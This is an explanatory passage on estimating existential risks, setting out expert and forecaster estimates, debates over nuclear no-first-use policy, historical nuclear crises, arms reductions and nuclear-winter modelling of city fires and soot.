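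This dispute matters little for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to remember them. If one in ten killed everyone, the historical record would understate a small yearly chance of nuclear war by only about a tenth, even by the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues. That error is far smaller than the differences between the priors.

### Predictions of doom that failed

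Optimists can point to many disasters that experts predicted and that never came. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued and more countries joined it, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The race continued and China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did when he wrote.

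Pessimists could excuse these failures in two ways, but neither helps much here. The first is that we only ever see failed predictions of human extinction, because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. This doesn't apply to Snow and Ehrlich, who predicted disasters that billions of people would have survived. The second is that warnings lead people to prevent the disasters. This could excuse Snow a little, because governments signed a test ban and a non-proliferation treaty in the 1960s. But Ehrlich wrote that the deaths would come despite any crash programme, and plant breeders had already been working on the new wheat for two decades before his book.

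The failed forecasts count against forecasters who were certain. Even if Snow's certainty meant only a 90% chance per decade, the probability of 81 quiet years would have been less than one in 100 million. Those quiet years count only weakly against a yearly chance of 1%. The failures also give us reason to distrust any argument that moves from a real danger to a near and definite date, because Snow and Ehrlich both described real dangers but underestimated how people would respond.

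Experts have wrongly predicted safety too. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Nobody could have foreseen that weapon from a record of false alarms about familiar ones.

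### Ord's estimates by cause

When there are no past cases to count, researchers have to rely on judgement. The best-known estimates are in Ord's 2020 book, which gives a rough chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
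| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

AI and engineered pandemics contribute about 13 of the total's 17 percentage points. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage contribute about 0.3 points between them, although most people have these dangers in mind when they doubt that civilisation will last. Someone who accepted the table would hardly change their view of humanity's prospects if all three dangers vanished.

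Ord's estimates for natural risks are well supported. Their total, about 1 in 10,000, is close to the upper limit implied by the survival record of the genus *Homo*. His large estimates are much less secure. For AI, he starts from a view common among experts when he wrote, that machines able to outperform people at almost every task had roughly an even chance of arriving within the century. He then argues that nobody should be shocked if such machines ended up in control. For engineered pandemics, he has to guess at the intentions and abilities of people who may not have been born yet. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. They already allow for the chance that governments will recognise the dangers and act.

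The low figures for nuclear war and climate change also exclude any collapse from which humanity would recover. Anyone who thinks recovery is unlikely, or who cares mainly about the next few centuries, has reason to give those dangers more weight than the table's figures suggest.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to find out how far informed people agree by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants came from two groups: experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general, and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and then debated in mixed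 groups, revising their forecasts as they went. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports forecasts of human extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction.

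Neither group predicted that those extinction rates would continue, but if they did, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 28% at the superforecasters' rate and about 1 in 2,800 at the experts' rate.

The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently than Ord does. Their median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. They considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to kill everyone, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. These ratios differ by a factor of more than 200. Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors, which may explain part of the difference but hardly all of it.

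*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate did not bring the two sides materially closer, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. If the disagreement had come from facts that only one group knew, debate should have narrowed it. Participants who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that a general outlook on the world explains some of the gap.

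The choice of participants may also explain some of it. Readers of the announcement noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a central concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried, so their median forecast should not be taken as the opinion of nuclear or biological specialists in general.

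The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 short-term questions from the tournament that could be checked by 2025. Experts and superforecasters did almost equally well. Both underestimated progress in AI. Systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both were too hopeful about green technology, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity. The more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, so the scores are no guide to which group to believe about extinction.

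The superforecasters' poor predictions about AI are a reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate for AI in particular. Dismissing their other estimates on the same grounds would be a mistake, because their low figures for nuclear war and pathogens depend little on how fast software improves.

Newer figures fall within the same wide range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction website, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would drive a major harmful event by 2050. That category is far broader than the end of civilisation, so the two groups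 could agree on it and still disagree about extinction.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified them, has also studied longer forecasts. In a 2023 study, he and his colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Over longer periods, accuracy also declined faster on the subjects where expertise had not helped in the short run.

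The study gives some hope that experts can forecast slow processes. A country that wants a bomb has to spend years building plants and training engineers, which experts can observe. Global warming is perhaps similar. Forecasters would have much less evidence about a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, or a microbe that escapes from a laboratory. Even 25 years is short compared with the periods over which people want to know whether civilisation will last.

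Getting feedback on forecasts is an even harder problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because the answers come slowly and good short-term proxies are difficult to find. Even the eventual answer might hardly help. No one could score the forecasts after extinction, and humanity's survival to 2100 would favour a 1% forecast of extinction over a 6% forecast by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

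People are also bad at expressing very small chances. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are used to probabilities and would probably be less affected, but nobody has shown how much less. Even a tenfold effect would be as large as many of the disagreements between them.

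Critics conclude that such numbers do more harm than good. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects to an estimate by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. She argues that the figure has no data behind it and makes a wild claim seem scientific. She is right that it is a personal judgement, and such estimates deserve much less trust than the upper limits on natural extinction risk, which are based on fossils.

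But describing the risk in words instead of numbers hides the disagreement. Ord and the median superforecaster could both say that engineered pandemics pose "a small but real risk" to humanity's survival, though Ord means about 1 in 30 and the superforecaster 1 in 10,000. A government that accepted Ord's figure would have reason to spend heavily on defences against pandemics, while one that accepted the superforecaster's might reasonably give priority to preventing nuclear war.

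## How nuclear first use could start a war, and whether renouncing it would help

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their leaders know that a nuclear attack on another nuclear power would probably bring one in return. Bunn therefore finds it hard to imagine a leader rationally deciding to start a nuclear war. It is easier to imagine a leader who is frightened, misinformed or losing a conventional war using a nuclear weapon before the opponent does, which strategists call *first use*. A government with a policy of *no first use* promises to use its nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. People have argued since the Cold War about whether such promises make nuclear war less likely.

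### From peace to a nuclear strike

Bunn divides the path to nuclear war into four stages: peace, crisis, conventional fighting and nuclear use. Suppose two nuclear powers have a 10% chance of an armed crisis in the next decade, a crisis has a 20% chance of turning into fighting, and fighting has a 5% chance of turning nuclear. The chance of nuclear use over the decade is then 0.1%, and halving any of the three probabilities would halve that chance. Bunn gives most weight to preventing crises, because once one begins, leaders have to act on poor information.

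A crisis could also skip stages, with nuclear weapons becoming involved before most people would call it a war. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts judged imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated how likely it was to lead to a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, a nuclear detonation in the region and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates implied that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45% chance it would do so before a hundred people had died.

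Bunn lists six motives for going first. A *pre-emptive* strike is meant to get ahead of an attack the leader thinks is coming. A *preventive* strike would stop a rival gaining dangerous capabilities later; in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. *Defensive* use would save the country, its government or an important ally from defeat. *Offensive* use would secure a victory, and *coercive* use would force an opponent to do something, as when the United States bombed Japan in 1945 to make it surrender. A leader might also fire weapons for fear of losing them to an enemy attack.

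A rival's promise of no first use could calm a leader who feared a nuclear attack. It would do little to restrain a leader whose army was collapsing, or who thought that a single small bomb would end a war on favourable terms. Bunn takes seriously the possibility that a leader facing a devastating defeat might believe that limited nuclear use could avert it, and that fear of escalation would stop the enemy from retaliating.

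A nuclear war could also start without any leader wanting one. A false alarm could lead a leader to retaliate for an attack that has not happened. A field commander could fire without orders, or use authority the leader had delegated in advance. A warhead could explode by accident and be mistaken for an attack. Bunn draws on the work of Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, to argue that accidents are more likely and more dangerous in a crisis.

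### How fear of an attack can cause one

Two governments that both want peace can still frighten each other into war, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. Suppose a leader must either strike now or wait. Striking first costs the country a, because the enemy will hit back with whatever weapons it has left. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If an attack does come, it costs b, which is greater than a because the enemy still has all its weapons. If the leader thinks the chance of an attack is p, the expected cost of waiting is p × b. Striking first looks cheaper when p × b is greater than a, which means when

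p > a/b

If striking first would lead to 50 million deaths and being attacked first would lead to 100 million, a leader has a reason to strike only if an attack seems more than 50% likely. If a first strike could destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, so that only 10 million people died, the threshold would fall to 10%. If both countries kept most of their weapons in submarines that nobody could find, striking first would save few lives. If 95 million people would still die, the threshold would be 95%.

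The enemy's leader is making the same calculation, so p depends partly on how frightened each side thinks the other is. Suppose a leader sees a 5% chance that the enemy has already decided to attack, and thinks that otherwise it would attack only out of fear. With a threshold of 50%, the leader would strike only if an undecided enemy seemed at least 47% likely to attack out of fear. If vulnerable forces lowered the threshold to 10%, about 5% would be enough.

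A promise of no first use lowers p only as far as the other side believes it. Suppose the threshold, a/b, is 10% and a leader puts the chance of attack at 20%. If the leader is 60% sure that the enemy's promise is sincere, and sees the same 20% risk if it isn't, p falls to 8% and the leader no longer has a reason to strike. If the leader is only 30% sure, p is 14% and the reason remains. Changing the nuclear forces raises the threshold instead. Moving weapons from exposed silos to submarines could lift it far above 20%, even if neither side trusted the other.

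The United States has long done something close to the opposite. Its policy of "damage limitation" requires enough weapons to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they leave the ground. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this encourages Russia or China to launch sooner in a crisis. In the model, damage limitation lowers *a* for Washington and raises *b* for its rivals, so the threshold falls on both sides. The policy does serve a purpose, since a lower *a* means fewer American deaths if war comes, but it also makes war more likely.

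In the model, a false alarm is also much more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have more reason to believe it. If a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, an alarm on a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, has only a 1% chance of being real. On a day when the chance of an attack is already 1 in 1,000, an alarm has a 91% chance of being real. If a rival's promise of no first use had lowered the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100,000, the alarm would have a 9% chance of being real. A leader who retaliates on a false alarm thinks the other side struck first, so his own promise hardly restrains him, but the rival's promise could if he believes it, because he would have more reason to doubt the alarm.

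Real leaders are probably more reluctant to strike than the model implies. Striking first makes a disaster certain, whereas waiting might avoid one, and few people would kill millions because of a 51% probability. The model also leaves out conventional war, which has been central to the debate about no first use.

### The argument over no first use

During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by other means. In a 1982 article, four former American officials asked the alliance to reconsider. They were President Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the diplomat George Kennan, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and the arms negotiator Gerard Smith. They sent President Reagan an advance copy, which is now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a digitised White House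 folder.

Bundy and colleagues argued that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest nuclear strike to stay limited. They saw the line between nuclear weapons and all others as the only clear barrier against general nuclear war, and NATO was planning to cross it. The threat to use nuclear weapons first had made sense when America had far more of them than the Soviet Union. By 1982, carrying it out would probably have destroyed the countries it protected, so the threat was becoming hard to believe. Bundy and colleagues wanted NATO to rely on stronger conventional forces and keep nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack. They admitted that no one knew how large those forces would have to be, and asked for the change to be studied rather than made immediately.

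Four West Germans, Karl Kaiser, Georg Leber, Alois Mertes and Franz-Josef Schulze, replied a few months later. Leber and Mertes, politicians from rival parties, restated the case in 1983 in *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, written to America's Catholic bishops, who were drafting their own statement on nuclear war. They argued that peace had lasted because a Soviet invasion would have carried an incalculable risk of nuclear destruction, and that a promise of no first use would make that risk calculable again. They thought the Soviet Union could then invade West Germany without endangering its own existence, and that the resulting war might well turn nuclear despite any promises. They also doubted that European voters would pay for larger armies.

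Both sides agreed that a conventional war in Europe could turn nuclear. They disagreed about how much the threat of first use reduced the chance of such a war. Suppose a major war had a 2% chance per decade of starting and, once started, a 20% chance of going nuclear, for a combined risk of 0.4%. If a promise not to use nuclear weapons first halved the chance of going nuclear, it would lower the combined risk as long as the chance of war stayed below 4% per decade. Nobody has been able to measure these probabilities, in 1982 or since. The Germans also had a reason to reject the promise even if it reduced the nuclear risk, because a conventional war would have devastated their country. For the survival of civilisation, the nuclear risk matters much more than the risk of a conventional war.

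The workshops that Kwong and colleagues ran give some support to the view that a nuclear war could stay limited. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional strike, less likely to stop after American nuclear use, and least likely to reach an American state. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone could hold this view and still think 30% of nuclear wars would end in attacks on an American state. The estimates also varied enormously. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Figures like these can't refute Bundy and colleagues, who claimed only that nobody could rely on a war staying limited.

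The end of the Cold War removed the Soviet armies that had made NATO feel weak. Scott Sagan argued in 2009 that the United States no longer needed to threaten first use, because its conventional forces could deal with non-nuclear attacks. Michael Gerson, a defence analyst, argued in 2010 that the American threat is useless if opponents don't believe it, and gives them a reason to fire early in a crisis if they do.

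Gerson's dilemma leaves out the possibility that opponents half-believe the threat. A 5% chance of an American nuclear strike might deter an invader, yet be far too low to provoke a pre-emptive attack from a country whose forces could survive one. The dilemma is much stronger when the opponent's weapons are exposed, as North Korea's are. Sagan's argument has also become less secure in Asia, since some participants in the workshop on China expected the conventional balance to favour Beijing by 2029.

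Brad Roberts, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Obama, opposes promising no first use mainly because of its effect on allies. Japan, South Korea and most of NATO have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones. Several allied governments objected when Obama considered the promise in 2016, and the Biden administration rejected it in 2022 as too risky. Roberts also doubts that Russia or China would believe it, and they have some reason not to. When the Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, NATO governments put little trust in it, and East German military papers that came to light after 1990 described exercises in which the Warsaw Pact used nuclear weapons early. The worst outcome would be a promise that only allies believed, because it would weaken the protection of Japan and South Korea without reassuring China.

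Worried allies might then build their own bombs. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the risk of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people. The median expert would raise their estimate of that risk by 30% if they learned that a country other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030. Most participants thought an American no-first-use policy would not change the risk, and more of the others expected the risk to fall than to rise.

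The survey is a serious problem for anyone who sees no first use as one of the main ways to prevent nuclear war. But its question was about a policy and didn't specify what would happen to the weapons. A 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books argued that a declaration would be more than a gesture, because it would force NATO to give up its plans for using battlefield nuclear weapons. A promise that led governments to withdraw vulnerable or short-range weapons could raise a/b as well as lower p, though a government could make those changes without the promise.

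Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert who died in 2022, preferred to campaign for "no use" rather than "no first use". He thought the unbroken record of non-use since 1945 was worth more than any statement about who would go first. Governments that refuse to promise no first use can still support that record, as Reagan did when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. "No use" is easier to agree on because it leaves open what a government should do if it is losing a conventional war.

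### What the nuclear powers promise now

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that this policy had not changed and would not change. In the same debate, he called on other nuclear states to give up first-use policies, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that China has also proposed a no-first-use agreement among the five officially recognised nuclear powers.

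American officials doubt China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because China has more than tripled its nuclear force. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that Beijing's latest white paper on arms control gives little explanation for the build-up. Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) reports that American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war. Chinese analysts regard the United States as the more aggressive power because it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats.

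The build-up doesn't show that China's promise is false, because a country that intends to strike second needs weapons that can survive the first blow, and a small force might not. It is harder to know what China would do if American conventional missiles began destroying its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* reports that some Chinese officials privately say they would treat such an attack as a nuclear one. If that is the real policy, the promise could fail to prevent nuclear first use in the kind of war over Taiwan that worries people most.

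India also promises no first use, but since 2003 it has kept the option of answering a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Its defence minister said in 2019 that the future of the policy would depend on circumstances. Pakistan, which has the weaker army, has never made such a promise and has built short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. Russia dropped the Soviet promise in 1993. The doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. NATO keeps the option of first use but says the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons are extremely remote.

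The United States retains the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies. In August 2026 senior officials previewed a review of its nuclear strategy. Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes but leave declared policy unchanged. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, wants options that a president might credibly use in a regional war, where American survival is not at stake. He thinks a president would probably refuse to order a large strategic strike over such a war. The review may also give less weight to damage limitation.

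These two changes would have opposite effects on the risk of nuclear first use. Less emphasis on damage limitation would give Russia and China less reason to fire early. More small nuclear weapons would make a first strike easier to order if a president believed the war would stay small. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) asks whether Washington will come to depend on threats to start a nuclear war. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands America's strategic forces, says the purpose is to make opponents less willing to use their own nuclear weapons. Officials have given little indication of whether the new weapons are meant for first use or retaliation.

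### Whether luck or restraint ended four crises

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kwong and colleagues cite a history of the crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who found that Kennedy's advisers were divided. The hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the option least likely to cause a nuclear war. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. When a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on 27 October, he did not retaliate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret American commitment to remove missiles from Turkey.

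The two leaders showed restraint, but they did not control everything. Also on 27 October, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. In other accounts the danger seems smaller. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about, and an American invasion force might have faced them.

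On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But relations between Moscow and Washington were unusually bad that month, and a warning is more convincing when an attack already seems likely. It was lucky that the system reported only five missiles, because a report of several hundred would have been harder to dismiss.

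Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused the next serious alarm. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by Kwong and colleagues, reports that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. Bunn gives the same figure, but for the case in which Ukraine threatened Crimea. Both versions are conditional, so 50% was not the overall chance of nuclear war. American officials warned Moscow of the consequences. In November the Russian army withdrew across the Dnipro river before Ukraine could surround it.

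Russia had therefore given up a regional capital that it had declared its own territory only weeks before, without using nuclear weapons. That is fairly good evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show what Putin would have done if the army had failed to escape. The threat also brought Russia some benefit. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said that fear of nuclear use had contributed to Washington's reluctance to supply long-range weapons. He thought even a rise in the probability of nuclear use from 5% to 15% was extremely serious. A government that has seen nuclear threats work will be less willing to renounce them.

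In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan, its deepest strikes there in 50 years. Four days of air combat, missile attacks and drone strikes followed, which Bunn calls the first fighting of this kind and scale between nuclear-armed states. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Both governments evidently knew how to stop. But India had sent soldiers across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016 and aircraft into Pakistan in 2019, and it went further again in 2025. Restraint in one crisis may make the next more dangerous if leaders conclude each time that they can safely go a little further.

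The fact that all four crises ended without nuclear war is weaker evidence of low risk than people often suppose. If each crisis had a one in three chance of causing a nuclear war, the lower of Kennedy's guesses about Cuba, the world would have had about a 20% chance of getting through all four. If each had a 5% chance, it would have had about an 81% chance. The outcome was therefore about four times as likely at the lower risk, which is helpful evidence but far from decisive. The details of the crises are more informative. In all four, leaders or officers held back when they understood the danger, but in Cuba nobody understood all of it.

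### Turning a forecast into a rate per century

In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The table converts their answers into rates per century, assuming that the yearly risk over the 21 years to 2045 would stay the same afterwards.

| Group | Median forecast to 2045 | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a chance per century | Chance per century of ending civilisation, if one such war in ten did so |
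|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 22% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| American public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 39% | 4.9% |

The one-in-ten fraction is only an illustration, and every figure in the last column depends on it. Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century. That would fit the superforecasters' rate if about one such war in 50 caused an existential catastrophe, and the experts' rate if about one in 240 did. So Ord could agree with either group about the chance of war and still think that such a war would be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

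The spread within each group matters as much as the gap between them. An expert at the 75th percentile thinks a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than not within a century if the rate stays the same, while one at the 25th percentile puts the chance below 5%. Earlier surveys varied as well. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but a 20% chance of an attack still leaves an 80% chance of none.

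The participants thought that events and policies could change the risk. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would more than double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The policies they considered most useful were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear powers, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25%, and reviews by each country of its own safeguards against accidents and false alarms, which would cut it by 20%. A package of six such measures would halve the risk, lowering the experts' estimate from 22% to about 11% per century. But they gave the network only a 15% chance of being set up on a timetable that assumed a decision within three years.

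### Fewer warheads, and no treaty

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, which is the strongest evidence that governments can reduce the danger. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew most of their battlefield nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Front-line commanders would have been more tempted to use these weapons than any others, because an advancing army could have captured them. Removing them probably reduced the chance of a nuclear war as well as the damage one could do.

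The total number of warheads is a poor measure of the risk of first use, however. A country with 300 exposed missiles may have more reason to fire early than one with 3,000 in submarines. Nearly all the reductions were American and Russian, while China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have added weapons. The United States still has about 1,800 warheads ready for prompt use, according to the Arms Control Association, and a war using many fewer could produce enough smoke to damage harvests far from the fighting.

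New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's forces and receive regular data about them, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Congress has provided money to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and has ordered plans for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. Advocates of a larger force say the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time. The Arms Control Association replies that if Washington gave up damage limitation, it would not need to match every new Chinese missile.

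The United States and Russia keep spare warheads in storage and could load many of them onto existing missiles within a few years, which would reverse part of what New START achieved. Rebuilding the tens of thousands of warheads they have dismantled since 1986 would take far longer.

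## What a nuclear war would do to food supply and society

A nuclear war between the United States, Russia and their allies could kill about 360 million people directly and leave more than five billion without food two years later. These estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) and describe the most severe war they studied. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) compares them with milder cases. If burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun, the planet would cool. This *nuclear winter* would cause hunger that killed far more people than the bombs.

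To reach a figure like five billion, researchers must estimate how many weapons explode and where, how much of each city burns, how much soot the fires make, how high it rises and how long it stays there. They then estimate how much the Earth cools and what happens to harvests and trade. They have some measurements from wildfires, volcanoes and the bombed cities of the Second World War, but nobody can test the whole chain, and an error at one step carries over into the next.

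### How many weapons, and what they hit

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled a war between the superpowers in which 5,000 megatons were detonated, over 300,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. They calculated that land temperatures would fall to −20°C within about a month. Critics objected that the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air (Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024). A later study of a similarly large war, using a modern climate model, still found a temperature drop of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years.

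Analysts can estimate how many warheads exist but not how many a leader would fire. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode on cities. That is more than the roughly 4,000 warheads Robock and colleagues counted as deployed worldwide in 2023, although countries could add some from storage.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, chose smaller numbers in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a report requested by Congress and published in June 2025. It proposes four scenarios for future research: 2,000 warheads in a large war between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 in a war between regional powers, and a single detonation. The committee assumed that countries would fire only half their weapons and keep the rest to deter others. It also asked for a realistic mix of urban and other targets, which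 could change the results a great deal because there is far less to burn around a missile silo in wheat fields than in a city.

Xia and colleagues' worst case is therefore better read as close to an upper limit than as a forecast. Robock and colleagues offer the scenarios only as illustrations and note that many other wars could produce the same amounts of soot.

### How cities burn

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima started a *firestorm* that burned about 13 square kilometres of the city. In a firestorm, many fires merge beneath one column of rising air, which draws in wind from every side. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its uneven terrain. Judging from the mass fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs light winds, many buildings alight at once and at least 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre. Hamburg, where conventional bombing started a firestorm in 1943,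 had between 120 and 470 kilograms per square metre. Most modern cities have no good figures for burnable material, and the National Academies committee warns that new building materials and fire standards may make the 1940s a poor guide.

Most of the recent dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) relied on earlier estimates of burnable material based on population density, and assumed that each bomb would burn as large an area as the Hiroshima bomb did. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball and the fire instead. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and were reluctant to pick a foreign city as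 a target, so they used data from a suburb of Atlanta. Hess (2020) compares the two studies in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

| | Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Reisner and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Burnable material per square metre | 126 to 945 kg in the top 50 targets | about 9 kg |
| Soot from the fires | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
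| Where the soot starts | 9 to 13.5 km up | mostly below 9 km |
| Time for soot in the air to fall by 63% | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Global cooling | 1.1°C in the first year, 1.6°C at worst | small, and gone within about five years |

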